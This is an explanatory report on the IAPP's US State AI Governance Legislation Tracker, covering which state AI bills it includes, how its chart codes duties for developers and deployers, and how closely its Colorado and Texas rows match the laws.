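# The IAPP US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker: scope and methods

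## What is the tracker, and who maintains it?

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) publishes the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), an online record of US state bills and laws that regulate how private organisations build or use artificial intelligence. It covers cross-sectoral measures, which apply across industries rather than only to one field such as health care. It is mainly for people in companies who have to work out which legal duties are coming.

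The tracker consists of an introductory page, a chart, a map and a directory. The introductory page explains why states have begun to legislate. The first bills mostly concerned state governments' own use of AI, while other states set up studies and task forces. Interest then moved to commercial products once generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) attracted public attention. The chart has one row per bill or law and one column per type of obligation, and the IAPP also issues it as a PDF. The map shows where states have enacted laws and where bills are still pending. The directory covers only states with enacted laws and gives each law's name, its effective date and a link to the text.

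The directory, for instance, lists the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act with its effective date of 1 January 2026. The chart lists the same law under its bill number, HB 149, with marks in two of the obligation columns.

The IAPP first published the tracker on 23 May 2024, days after Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 205). At that point only Colorado and Utah had enacted laws of the kind it covers, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Tracking US State AI Governance Legislation*. By 6 October 2025 the directory listed seven laws from Colorado, Utah, California and Texas. The PDF chart of 3 March 2026, IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), lists eight laws from those four states and New York. It also has 55 rows of active bills from 22 states, and two inactive bills from New Mexico.

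This report describes the March 2026 copy of the chart, the latest found, and the introductory page as it stood in October 2025. A newer version may well exist online, since the PDF directs readers to the IAPP's website for the current one, and the association updated a sister resource, the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2023) by Jones, Simpson and Denney, as recently as 6 October 2026. Colorado repealed and replaced SB 205 in May 2026, before it took effect, and in July the governor of Illinois signed an AI law modelled on those of California and New York, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The March chart predates both changes, so it still lists SB 205 among the signed laws and all twelve Illinois rows as pending bills.

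### The association and its neutrality

The IAPP is a not-for-profit membership organization founded in 2000. It began as an association for people who handle privacy compliance and has since expanded its mission to include AI governance and what it calls digital responsibility. The IAPP counts more than 100,000 professionals in its community, with members in 155 countries. It runs conferences and training and awards professional certifications, including one for AI governance.

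The IAPP also describes itself as policy neutral. According to Grant Thornton's *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, an undated background note from when the association had some 45,000 members, this means that the IAPP does not lobby or argue for any position on privacy issues. In the tracker's PDF, the IAPP states that neither a mark nor an empty cell in the chart conveys an "editorial or policy position". The tracker does not rank the states or include a model bill.

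This kind of neutrality still leaves plenty of room for judgement, because someone at the IAPP has to decide whether a bill is broad enough to include and whether a clause amounts to, say, a duty to assess risks. The association also has a stake in the subject, if not in any particular bill, because it trains and certifies the people companies hire to comply with such laws. Certified professionals can claim continuing-education credit for the tracker. The chart reflects that readership, with columns that sort bills by what an organisation would have to do. No column records the penalty for failing to do it.

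### The privacy tracker as a model

The format appears to come from the IAPP's older *US State Privacy Legislation Tracker*, credited to Botero, which covers comprehensive bills on the use of personal information. Like the AI tracker, it combines a chart, a map and a directory. Its chart has columns for fourteen common provisions, divided between consumer rights and business obligations, with an "X" wherever a bill contains one. The AI chart uses numbers instead of an X because AI bills often put different duties on the organisation that makes a system and the organisation that uses it.

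The IAPP also reused some text directly. In the October 2025 copy of the AI tracker's introductory page, a drop-down section meant to give the IAPP's view on which AI laws count as broadly applicable contains text about privacy law instead. It discusses Florida's Digital Bill of Rights and Washington's My Health My Data Act, and explains when a privacy bill is too narrow to be "comprehensive". This looks like an editing mistake, but it suggests that the staff had the earlier resource closely in mind.

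Privacy and AI governance also overlap in law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan point out in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that many state privacy statutes already let consumers opt out of, or question, automated decisions with legal significance. The IAPP, as a privacy association, was therefore reading bills about automated decisions before states began to write separate AI acts.

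### The people who keep it up to date

The IAPP credits two contributors on the introductory page: Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, its managing director in Washington, D.C., and David Botero, a Westin Fellow. Zweifel-Keegan also wrote *US state AI legislation*, the IAPP's review of the 2025 session, with Richard Sentinella, the IAPP's AI governance research fellow. The review explains several things that the chart leaves out.

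A Westin Fellow is an early-career researcher who spends a year at the IAPP, generally from August to August, according to the association's *The legacy of Dr. Alan Westin*. The IAPP (2013) set up the fellowship as a paid residency for recent graduates and named it after Alan Westin, a Columbia University professor whose 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom* helped found the field. Fellows spend most of the year on the research team's output, and a call for applications on Opportunity Desk (2024) lists maintaining the IAPP's online resources among their duties.

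Part of the work therefore falls to people who soon leave. According to the list in IAPP's *Westin Fellowship program*, three successive groups of fellows served between the tracker's launch in May 2024 and the March 2026 chart. Botero and William Simpson were the third group. By October 2026, Simpson had moved to a law firm, and a new Westin Fellow, Vasilios Antonopoulos, was among the contributors to the global tracker. On the usual calendar, Botero's fellowship would also have ended in August 2026.

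Turnover among fellows could make the tracker's coding less consistent, and this would be hard to detect from outside. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a vaguely worded clause requires an "assessment", and the chart does not show who coded which row. If a mark changes between editions, the legislature may have amended the bill, or a new fellow may have read the same words differently. To limit this problem, the IAPP prints a short definition of every column, which a newcomer can follow. Zweifel-Keegan, himself a fellow in 2016–2017, provides continuity as co-author of both the 2025 and the 2026 session articles. The August handover also helps, since most state legislatures have finished their regular sessions by then.

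On the introductory page, the IAPP gives an email address for its research team and asks readers to send in any state AI governance bill that is missing. This is a sensible precaution for a small staff following fifty legislatures, although these bills still have to meet the IAPP's test of breadth.

### Why the bills come from the states

Congress has passed no general AI law, only narrower ones such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires social media platforms to remove non-consensual explicit images, including synthetic ones, when the person depicted asks. Broader proposals have stalled. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On most questions about what a company may do with AI, the only AI-specific laws, if any, are state laws.

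The states moved quickly into that space. The National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, counted 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Those totals include the many single-industry bills that the IAPP leaves out, so its chart lists only a small share of the bills counted. Texas lawmakers had already filed more than 30 AI-related bills by 20 November 2026 for a session that opens in January 2027, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*.

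The federal government has tried several times to limit state AI laws. In May 2025 a House committee proposed a moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate dropped it from the budget package. At the end of that year President Donald Trump issued an executive order that set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to win in court. Congress has more power, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill, released by two House members in June 2026, that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. If Congress passed a bill like this, some laws in the tracker would stay on the books but be unenforceable.

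A legislator introduces a state bill in one chamber, where a committee studies it and often rewrites it. If that chamber passes the bill, it moves to the other chamber and usually goes through committee again. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor signs or vetoes it. The IAPP groups the states' differing procedures into six stages, from "introduced" to "signed". These stages don't fit every state exactly, since Nebraska, for example, has only one chamber.

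Most bills fail, and in the 2025 session they failed at different stages. Connecticut's SB 2 passed the senate but never came to a vote in the house. Virginia's HB 2094, a less strict bill similar to the Colorado law, passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. A law's content may still change after it is signed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful AI models, on condition that the legislature would later amend it to resemble California's law. A signed law may also never take effect, as happened with SB 205.

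### The terms that the bills share

Much of the legislation in the tracker uses the same few terms, which are easiest to understand through an example. Suppose a software company trains a model on old rental records. The model takes in a person's income, credit history and any eviction filings, and returns a score from 0 to 100. A letting agency buys the software and rejects every applicant who scores below 60.

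The software company is the **developer**, the organisation that builds an AI system or substantially modifies one. The agency is the **deployer**, the organisation that uses the system in its dealings with people. One business can be both, such as a large landlord that builds its own scoring tool.

The software is an **automated decision-making system** because its output makes, or helps to make, a decision about a person. Many bills would still cover it if the agency's staff looked at the score and then made up their own minds, but legislatures differ over how much the output must influence the decision. Whether to rent someone a flat is a **consequential decision**, one that seriously affects access to something important. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, mentions access to jobs, health care, education and housing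 in Colorado. A system that suggests films would not be making consequential decisions.

**Algorithmic discrimination** is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. Differential treatment is the simpler case, such as software that takes off points for an applicant's religion. Differential impact can arise without such a rule. For example, if landlords in a city have long filed for eviction against Black tenants more readily than against white tenants with the same payment record, a model that gives heavy weight to eviction filings will score Black applicants lower, even though it has no information about race. Whether that difference is unlawful depends on the applicable anti-discrimination law, including any justification it allows the landlord to offer.

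Bills separate developers from deployers because each knows things the other does not. The software company knows what data went into the model and where it performs badly, while the agency knows that it set the cut-off at 60 and whether anyone looks at the rejected applications. So legislators tend to ask the developer for documentation and the deployer for an assessment of how the system works in use. The person being scored may also get rights. In a 2024 survey of this legislation, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, found that the common ones were notice and explanation, correction, and an appeal or opt-out. With these rights, an applicant who scored 58 could learn that software had played a part, point out that one of the eviction filings concerned somebody else, and ask for a human to review the decision.

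Other bills focus mainly on the technology rather than the decisions it is used to make. Some require labels on the output of generative AI. Others address the catastrophic harm that frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, might cause. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are frontier-model laws, and neither was written to address anything like the letting agency's score. The March 2026 chart marks obligations under both laws for developers only.

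## Which bills does it include, and which does it leave out?

The chart includes a state AI bill only if the bill explicitly applies to private-sector organisations. According to the IAPP's accompanying notes, the chart leaves out bills that concern only government, bills that would create a task force or advisory council, and sectoral bills.

### The written rules

The tracker excludes a lot of legislation by leaving out bills that apply only to government. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, a preliminary review of more than 1,000 state AI bills, found that public-sector governance was the most common theme, with 223 bills. The IAPP explains on the tracker's introductory page that standards for government use influence AI policy but generally impose no immediate obligations on private organisations.

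That is partly fair, but a company that sells software to a state agency may have to meet the agency's standards to win the contract. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, FPF's review of the 2025 sessions, did count government bills likely to impose requirements on vendors. They also discuss Kentucky's SB 4, a law on government use of AI that has no row in the IAPP's chart.

The IAPP gives no separate reason for leaving out bills that create task forces and advisory councils, but the same logic seems to apply. A company has nothing to comply with until the council has reported and the legislature has acted on its findings.

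The IAPP omits sectoral bills because they apply narrowly, although they do bind companies. A bill that covered only automated decisions in housing, such as a letting agency's rejection of applicants with low scores, would be sectoral even if it applied to every landlord in the state. A bill that covered the same rental decisions along with hiring, lending and insurance would be cross-sectoral, and the IAPP would include it.

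The IAPP gives two examples of laws it excludes, both concerning employment. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to regularly audit the algorithms they use for employment decisions for bias. As a city law, it would not normally belong in a tracker of state legislation anyway. The other is Illinois HB 3773, passed in 2024 and now Public Act 103-0804. *US state AI legislation*, the IAPP's review of the 2025 session, describes it as requiring employers to notify current and prospective employees when they use an AI system in the employment context.

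Other trackers set their scope differently. Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) groups Illinois's HB 3773 with Colorado's SB 205 as the only two laws signed out of 20 bills on automated decision-making introduced that year. The two laws overlap considerably, since both address algorithmic discrimination and, as the IAPP notes, most cross-sectoral bills would also cover employment. But a company that reads only the IAPP's chart will learn about the Colorado law and not the Illinois one.

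IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* similarly leaves out sectoral laws, to avoid comparing "apples to oranges". The argument has some force for AI too. Illinois HB 1806, for example, limits what licensed therapists may do with AI, and its rules would fit badly into columns for governance programmes and developer documentation.

### Narrow laws that still count as cross-sectoral

A "cross-sectoral" law may cover only some types of AI. Going by the letters in the scope column, only 14 of the 65 rows in the March 2026 chart contain provisions for AI systems in general. The other 51 cover only particular types of system, and 22 of those deal with generative AI alone.

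California's AB 2013 is one of the 22. It requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they used for training. The law isn't sectoral in the IAPP's sense, even though it concerns one technology and, in the chart, one kind of obligation. A developer has the same duty whether its customers are hospitals, law firms or film studios.

California's SB 53 is a harder case because so few companies operate at a scale where they have to follow it. *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, a joint presentation by FPF and the IAPP (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), summarises the thresholds in the California and New York frontier-model laws as 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training a model) and $500 million. In SB 53, the $500 million is annual revenue.

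The explanatory text on the introductory page would seem to keep SB 53 out. This is the passage about "comprehensive" bills that the IAPP carried over from its privacy tracker, and it describes three ways for a bill to be too narrow:

- in scope, if it applies only to certain types of data, such as health data, or to certain people, such as children;
- in coverage, if it applies to a single industry or if its thresholds catch, in practice, only a handful of companies;
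- in rights, if it gives consumers only one or two rights over their data.

The test for coverage comes from a dispute over whether privacy trackers should include Florida's Digital Bill of Rights. *Defining comprehensive: Florida, Washington and the scope of state tracking* explains why the IAPP's privacy tracker omitted it. Most of the law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in global annual revenue that also earn at least half their revenue from online advertising, operate a smart-speaker service, or run an app store with at least 250,000 apps. The IAPP concluded that only a handful of companies qualified. Of the seven other privacy trackers it checked, four also left Florida out and three included it.

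SB 53 resembles the Florida law in this respect. If the IAPP applied the coverage test to AI bills, it would have to remove SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the pending frontier-model bills. The scope test would remove even more. If a law about one type of AI counts as narrow, as a law about one type of data does, only Texas's HB 149 would remain of the eight signed laws.

The IAPP does not apply these tests to AI. In practice it seems to consider whether a law is tied to one industry or setting, regardless of how many companies the law covers. This rule is sensible for frontier models, because businesses in every industry use them and a catastrophic failure would not stay within one sector. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) also places SB 53 under broad mandates on developers. The IAPP should still replace the privacy text, since anyone who relied on that text would expect a very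 different chart.

### Chatbots and other unclear cases

Chatbot laws don't fit this practical rule very well. In 2026, Washington's legislature passed HB 1170, on the provenance of AI-generated content, and HB 2225, on chatbots (LexBlog, 2026). The IAPP's March chart includes HB 1170 as a generative AI bill but leaves out HB 2225, even though most of the chatbots that worry legislators run on generative AI and people in any industry can deploy one.

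Botero and Zweifel-Keegan say that the tracker misses some current trends because many of the bills are sector-specific. But their article also lists chatbots and pricing algorithms as types of AI system, alongside generative AI, frontier models and automated decision-making. The chart has scope letters for the last three but none for chatbots or pricing. This may be because many chatbot bills focus on children or mental health, and so are narrow in subject. That would not explain why the chart omits Maine's LD 1727, which FPF describes simply as a chatbot transparency law. The chart does include Utah's AI Policy Act, a law about disclosing the use of generative AI.

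A comparison with FPF's list of enacted laws brings out some further limits. In the supplement to their report, Gluck and colleagues list eleven laws with direct implications for industry that governors had signed in 2025 by the time of publication. Only two of them, Texas's HB 149 and Utah's SB 226, are in the IAPP's March 2026 chart. (SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were still awaiting the governors' decisions, later joined them.)

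Of the nine missing laws, four concern health care and one concerns critical infrastructure, so the sectoral rule accounts for them. Two more are about chatbots or AI companions. The remaining two raise different problems:

- Connecticut's SB 1295 amends the state's privacy law. It requires impact assessments for certain automated decisions and gives consumers rights to access and review them. These duties apply across industries and look much like those in the chart, but the IAPP's written rules do not mention AI provisions inside privacy statutes. Its separate privacy tracker is the more natural place to look.
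- Arkansas's HB 1876 settles who owns AI-generated content. It applies across industries too, but it gives a company no governance duty that the chart could record.

Connecticut's law matters more for compliance. Gluck and colleagues found that no state enacted a new standalone law on high-risk automated decisions in 2025. The new duties came through amendments and regulations, including rules from California's privacy agency, so a reader who saw only the AI chart could conclude that there were none.

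### Why the bill counts differ

Published totals for state AI legislation vary by more than a factor of ten, and much of the variation comes from scope.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | 2025 | AI-related bills of all kinds | 1,033 |
| NCSL, as reported by the IAPP | 2025 | Private-sector AI bills | 589 |
| FPF's coding of the NCSL bills | 2025 | Bills with an obligation on industry | 295 |
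| FPF's own list | 2025 | Bills that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI | 210, in 42 states |
| IAPP chart | 3 March 2026 | Rows for cross-sectoral private-sector bills and laws | 65, in 25 states |

The phrase "private-sector bill" can be loose, as figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) show. Gluck and colleagues reviewed the NCSL's 1,033 bills and coded 295 as placing an obligation on industry and 685 as placing none, which leaves 53 unaccounted for. A bill could concern private companies without requiring anything of them, for instance by offering grants, and this may explain part of the gap between the 589 private-sector bills and FPF's 295.

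FPF's own list is shorter because it omits bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and whole subjects such as elections, housing and public education. About 160 of its 210 bills (76 per cent) impose obligations on industry. This group is probably the closest available comparison with the IAPP's chart, but it still has more than twice as many bills. Much of the difference comes from health and employment bills, which the IAPP leaves out.

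However, the three sources cover different periods. NCSL and FPF counted bills from 2025. The IAPP's chart is a snapshot from March 2026 and contains four laws from 2024, bills carried over from 2025, and new bills from 2026. It no longer lists some prominent bills that failed, such as Virginia's HB 2094, which was vetoed.

The two counts also use different units. Nine of the chart's 65 rows pair a house bill with its senate counterpart, so the chart lists 74 bill numbers. Dividing 65 by 1,033, which gives about 6 per cent, therefore does not measure the share of state AI bills that the IAPP covers.

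### The cost of leaving out sectoral bills

Leaving out sector-specific bills mattered less when the most important proposals were broad. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that broad proposals had become less common in 2026, as legislators turned to specific harms from chatbots, health-related systems and algorithmic pricing. Early in the year, they counted more than 60 bills in 30 states that were mainly about chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later put the number of chatbot-specific bills at nearly 100, more than the total number of rows in the IAPP's chart.

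Many of these bills have become law. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan list new chatbot laws in Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington, and Georgia followed in May, according to LexBlog. The March chart has no rows for Idaho, Oregon or Georgia. Colorado's legislature passed a chatbot bill and two bills on AI in health care in the same session that it replaced SB 205.

Whether the chart covers a pricing rule can depend on what else the legislature puts in the same bill. Maryland's HB 895 and Connecticut's SB 5 both prohibit retailers and delivery services from using a consumer's personal data to set an individual price. Maryland has no row in the March chart, but SB 5 has one because it is a multi-part bill that also regulates frontier-model developers. According to LexBlog, the final version of SB 5 also contains rules on companion chatbots and AI in employment. The governor signed it on 29 May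 2026, according to the law-firm alert *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026).

The IAPP writes in its notes to the chart that sectoral laws have important implications for a broad set of businesses, and it covers them in separate articles. *Retrospective*, by Stauss and Lamont, reviews the sectoral privacy and AI laws of 2024. The IAPP's review of the 2025 session has a section on bills that would stop insurers from using AI to deny health claims, stop landlords from using it to set rents, or restrict deepfakes in elections.

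These articles help readers understand trends, but they can't replace a tracker. An article describes selected bills as they stood on the day of publication, and nobody updates it when a committee rewrites a bill. It also lacks the chart's columns, so readers can't quickly compare what the bills require. The letting agency could learn from the 2025 review that New York's A 3125A would regulate automated housing decisions, but it would have to check the legislature's website or another service to find out what had happened to the bill since then.

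If the chart included every sectoral bill, it would have hundreds of rows, and a small staff would struggle to keep them accurate. A separate chart for chatbot bills, like the one FPF updates every Thursday, would be more manageable and would fill the largest gap.

Broad bills still need tracking. The IAPP found in 2025 that the number of cross-sectoral bills on its list had risen steadily each year. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), New York's Senate sent the Assembly S 1169 in June 2026, a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination that would require independent audits of high-risk systems. The bill was already in the IAPP's March chart.

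## How does the chart record what a bill requires?

Each row gives a bill's state, status and number, the kinds of AI it covers and the types of duty it contains. A number in a duty column shows which organisations have that duty. It does not show how demanding the duty is or who is exempt, and some provisions marked as duties are optional.

### How to read a row

The IAPP places every bill at one of six stages:

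- introduced: the bill is on the floor of one chamber but not yet in committee;
- in committee: committees in that first chamber are working on it;
- in cross chamber: the first chamber has passed it and sent it to the other;
- in cross committee: committees in the second chamber are working on it;
- passed: both chambers have passed it;
- signed: the governor has signed it into law.

The chart has no stage for a veto or for a law taking effect. In March 2026, Texas's HB 149 had been in force for two months and Colorado's SB 205 had not taken effect, but the chart lists both as signed.

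The scope column uses four letters. A means the bill has provisions that apply to every type of AI system it covers. F stands for frontier, foundation and general-purpose models, D for automated decision-making systems, and G for generative AI or synthetic content. An asterisk means some provisions apply only to systems trained on personal data, as in Iowa's HB 406 (A*). Thirteen of the 65 rows have more than one letter.

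The rest of the row consists of twelve duty columns in four groups.

| Group | Column | What the bill requires |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Programme and documentation | Policies, procedures or a risk-management programme, with internal records |
| | Assessments | Risk, impact or rights assessments |
| | Training | Staff training in AI governance |
| | Responsible individual | A designated AI governance officer or similar person |
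| Transparency | General notice | A public statement about AI policies or systems |
| | Labelling/notification | A label on a consumer-facing system, or notice before its use |
| | Explanation/incident reporting | Reasons for a decision, or a report of an incident |
| | Developer documentation | Information from developers to deployers |
| Assurance | Registration | A licence, or advance disclosure to a government body |
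| | Third-party review | An outside audit or assessment |
| Individual rights | Opt out/appeal | An alternative to the AI decision, an opt-out or an appeal |
| | Nondiscrimination | Steps to avoid or reduce discriminatory effects, or a duty of care |

A filled cell contains one or more numbers: 1 for deployers, 2 for developers and 3 for distributors, including integrators and importers. The company that built the rental-scoring software would look for 2s, and the letting agency that uses it would look for 1s. Only four rows contain a 3.

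Some columns combine quite different duties. A bill that requires letting agencies to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down would get a mark under explanation/incident reporting, and so would a bill that requires frontier developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. The IAPP acknowledges the difference but groups the two duties because both involve telling someone about a system's behaviour after the fact.

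### The Colorado row, cell by cell

The row for SB 205 has the scope letter D and eight filled cells: 1,2; 1,2; 1,2; 1; 1,2; 2; 1; and 1,2. The table below matches them, in order, to the duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). On this reading, the empty columns are training, responsible individual, registration and third-party review. The Act, which has since been repealed, did not expressly require any of these.

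| Column | Mark | Deployer's duty | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme and documentation | 1,2 | Run a risk-management programme and keep assessment records | No programme, but document testing, data governance and risk mitigation |
| Assessments | 1,2 | Assess the system's impact on deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | No assessment, but give deployers the information they need for theirs |
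| General notice | 1,2 | Summarise on its website the high-risk systems it uses and how it manages their risks | Publish a similar summary of the systems it offers |
| Labelling/notification | 1 | Tell people before a decision that a high-risk system will play a part, and tell them when they are interacting with AI | Ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI |
| Explanation/incident reporting | 1,2 | Give reasons for an adverse decision, and report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general | Report risks of discrimination to the attorney general and known deployers |
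| Developer documentation | 2 | None | Tell deployers about the system's uses, training data, limitations and evaluation |
| Opt out/appeal | 1 | Offer an appeal against an adverse decision | None |
| Nondiscrimination | 1,2 | Take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | The same, for the system's intended and contracted uses |

Most of the chart's marks match the requirements. A system was "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one, so the rental score would have qualified. If the agency rejected an applicant, it would have had to explain how much the score contributed to the decision, what type of data the system had used and where the data came from. The applicant could have corrected any wrong data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. The chart has no separate column for the right to correct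 data.

The 2 under programme and documentation is harder to explain. The Colorado General Assembly did not require developers to run a risk-management programme. It did require them to give deployers a description of their testing and data governance, but that requirement already accounts for the 2 under developer documentation.

Another possible explanation is the Act's affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. A developer could use this defence if it had found and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The developer also had to comply with a recognised risk-management framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) together with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The IAPP counts voluntary measures, so it may have counted this one.

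The 2 under assessments is also doubtful. Developers had to supply information for the deployer's impact assessment, where feasible, through documents "such as model cards, dataset cards, or other impact assessments". The last phrase may be the reason for the mark, but in context it describes a way to pass on information and does not create a separate duty to assess anything.

The labelling cell has the opposite problem, because it should probably contain a 2 as well as a 1. Any "deployer or other developer" that made a consumer-facing AI system available had to tell consumers they were interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The duty was not limited to high-risk systems. Since the Act defined a deployer as a business that used a high-risk system, the duty covered the maker of an ordinary customer-service chatbot more clearly than the shop that used it. The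 scope letter D leaves this out, so "A,D", which the IAPP gives to two Massachusetts bills, would have been more accurate.

The row does not show exemptions. A letting agency with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could have skipped the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website summary, which are three of the seven cells marked 1. To qualify, it would have had to use the system as the developer intended, not train it on the agency's own data, and give consumers any equivalent assessment the developer supplied. Some banks and insurers already subject to comparable rules would have counted as fully compliant with the Act.

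### Optional measures with the same mark

Many AI bills offer a safe harbour, or protection from liability, to organisations that voluntarily adopt measures such as a risk-management programme or an impact assessment. In its review of the 2025 session, the IAPP says the tracker treats these voluntary measures the same as mandatory ones. The notes in the PDF don't mention this and define every column in terms of "requirements", so a reader with only the PDF could easily assume that every mark represents a legal duty.

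The row for Texas's HB 149 has the scope letter A and two filled cells: 1,2,3, most likely under programme and documentation, and 1,2, most likely under nondiscrimination. But the law, now in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, does not require a private company to set up a risk-management programme, although it gives companies two reasons to have one.

After a consumer complaint, the attorney general may investigate and demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with any performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards after deployment. The IAPP takes this to presuppose that companies already have robust internal governance, and a company that kept no records would struggle to answer.

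The other reason is a defence under which a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback, testing or following state agency guidelines. The defence also covers violations discovered through an internal review, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

A Texas letting agency therefore breaks no rule by lacking a risk programme, although it loses one possible defence if something goes wrong. The chart has a 1 for both the Texas law and SB 205, even though under SB 205 an agency too large for the small-deployer exemption would have broken the law just by using the scoring software without a programme.

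Marks for third-party review may be ambiguous in the same way. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note that AI bills that don't address frontier models often recommend third-party assessments instead of requiring them. Illinois's SB 3261, by contrast, would require frontier developers to hire an auditor to report on whether they are following their safety plans.

### Bills that cover several technologies

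Legislators increasingly put separate rules for different technologies into one bill. The IAPP acknowledges that the tracker does not show which rule goes with which technology. The row for Vermont's HB 341, for example, has the letters F, D and G and five filled cells. A company that makes only an image generator can't tell from the row whether all five duties or just one would apply to it.

The IAPP also gives HB 149 as an example of this "grab-bag" approach, although its row has only one letter. The Texas Legislature put several kinds of rule into the law:

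- No one may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite people to self-harm, violence or crime.
- No one may develop or distribute a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.
- Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, and government agencies must tell consumers when they are interacting with AI.
- Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care.

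The chart has no column for most of these rules, and its two filled cells show little of their variety. The 3 in the first cell seems to mean that distributors have a general governance duty, but the law's only prohibition that mentions distributing an AI system is the one on sexually explicit content.

### Why counting cells does not measure strictness

Counting filled cells is an unreliable way to rank the laws by burden, even though it sometimes gives a reasonable result. SB 205 has eight filled cells and HB 149, the Texas law, has two, which fits the IAPP's view that the Texas law is less burdensome than many recent bills.

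The IAPP warns on the introductory page that a mark "does not imply identical obligations", because the wording of bills varies widely. For example, Colorado's SB 205 and Texas's HB 149 both appear to have the mark 1,2 under nondiscrimination. Colorado's duty of reasonable care covered foreseeable risks of unlawful differential impact as well as treatment. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

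The rental model's reliance on eviction filings lowers Black applicants' scores. If that difference was unlawful and the agency could reasonably have foreseen it, SB 205 would have required the agency to take reasonable care to protect applicants from it. In Texas, the lower scores alone would not violate HB 149.

The cells also represent very different amounts of work. A requirement to post a summary on a website fills one cell, and so does a requirement to do a yearly impact assessment of every high-risk system. New York's S 1169, the pending bill that would require independent audits, has eight filled cells containing thirteen numbers. SB 205 has the same totals, although it required no outside audit.

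The chart would also record the same 1 for deployers under bills with different rights of appeal. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found such rights in twelve bills from at least eight states in 2026. Most of those bills would let a person submit documents to a human reviewer, who could overturn the decision and would have to explain the reasoning within a set time. SB 205 called only for an opportunity to appeal, with human review where feasible.

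The chart's lack of a penalty column is also a problem, because the Future of Privacy Forum's 2024 survey treated enforcement as one of five common parts of these bills. Texas's HB 149 gives a company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured but didn't, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not have cured. Neither HB 149 nor SB 205 lets individuals sue under it, but some of the 2026 bills that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe would. Whether individuals can sue could easily matter more to a company than whether a bill has one more cell filled in on the chart.

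When the tracker first came out, Baker Botts described it as a general comparison tool that encourages users to read the laws themselves. The PDF links to the bills, which makes this fairly easy. Readers may want to check the number of the bill that opens, because the link for Virginia's HB 713 and SB 365 in the March 2026 copy appears to lead to HB 2094, which the governor vetoed in 2025. The scope letters and numbers can help a company decide which bills to open, but the company will have to read the bills for their definitions, exemptions and penalties.

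## What does the tracker show about Colorado's AI Act and its spread to other states?

In the March 2026 chart, Colorado's SB 205 is the only signed law with the scope letter D, for automated decision-making. Colorado repealed it two months later. Of the chart's 55 rows for active bills, 19 also have a D, so legislatures in nine states were considering rules on the same subject. The chart does not show where the idea for these bills came from or which bills had already failed.

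### A Colorado law with a Connecticut model

Colorado's and Utah's laws, the only two enacted laws in the tracker at its launch, had little in common. Cooley's *Utah, Colorado Pave Way for AI-Specific State Laws* explains that Utah's act applied to anyone who used generative AI to interact with a person in an activity covered by the state's consumer protection laws. Colorado's SB 205 applied to businesses that developed AI systems or used high-risk ones.

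Colorado was the first state to enact a law of its kind, but its legislators worked from a Connecticut bill. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's SB 205, drafted it in close cooperation with Connecticut state senator James Maroney. EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) describes SB 205 as closely mirroring Maroney's SB 2 of the same year. SB 2 passed Connecticut's senate but died in the house after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. According to MultiState, Colorado's legislators approved SB 205 a day after that threat, on the last day of their session.

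Someone who looked only at enacted laws would therefore get the order of influence backwards. When Connecticut took up the subject again in 2025, it borrowed partly from Colorado's act, which had itself drawn on Connecticut's earlier bill.

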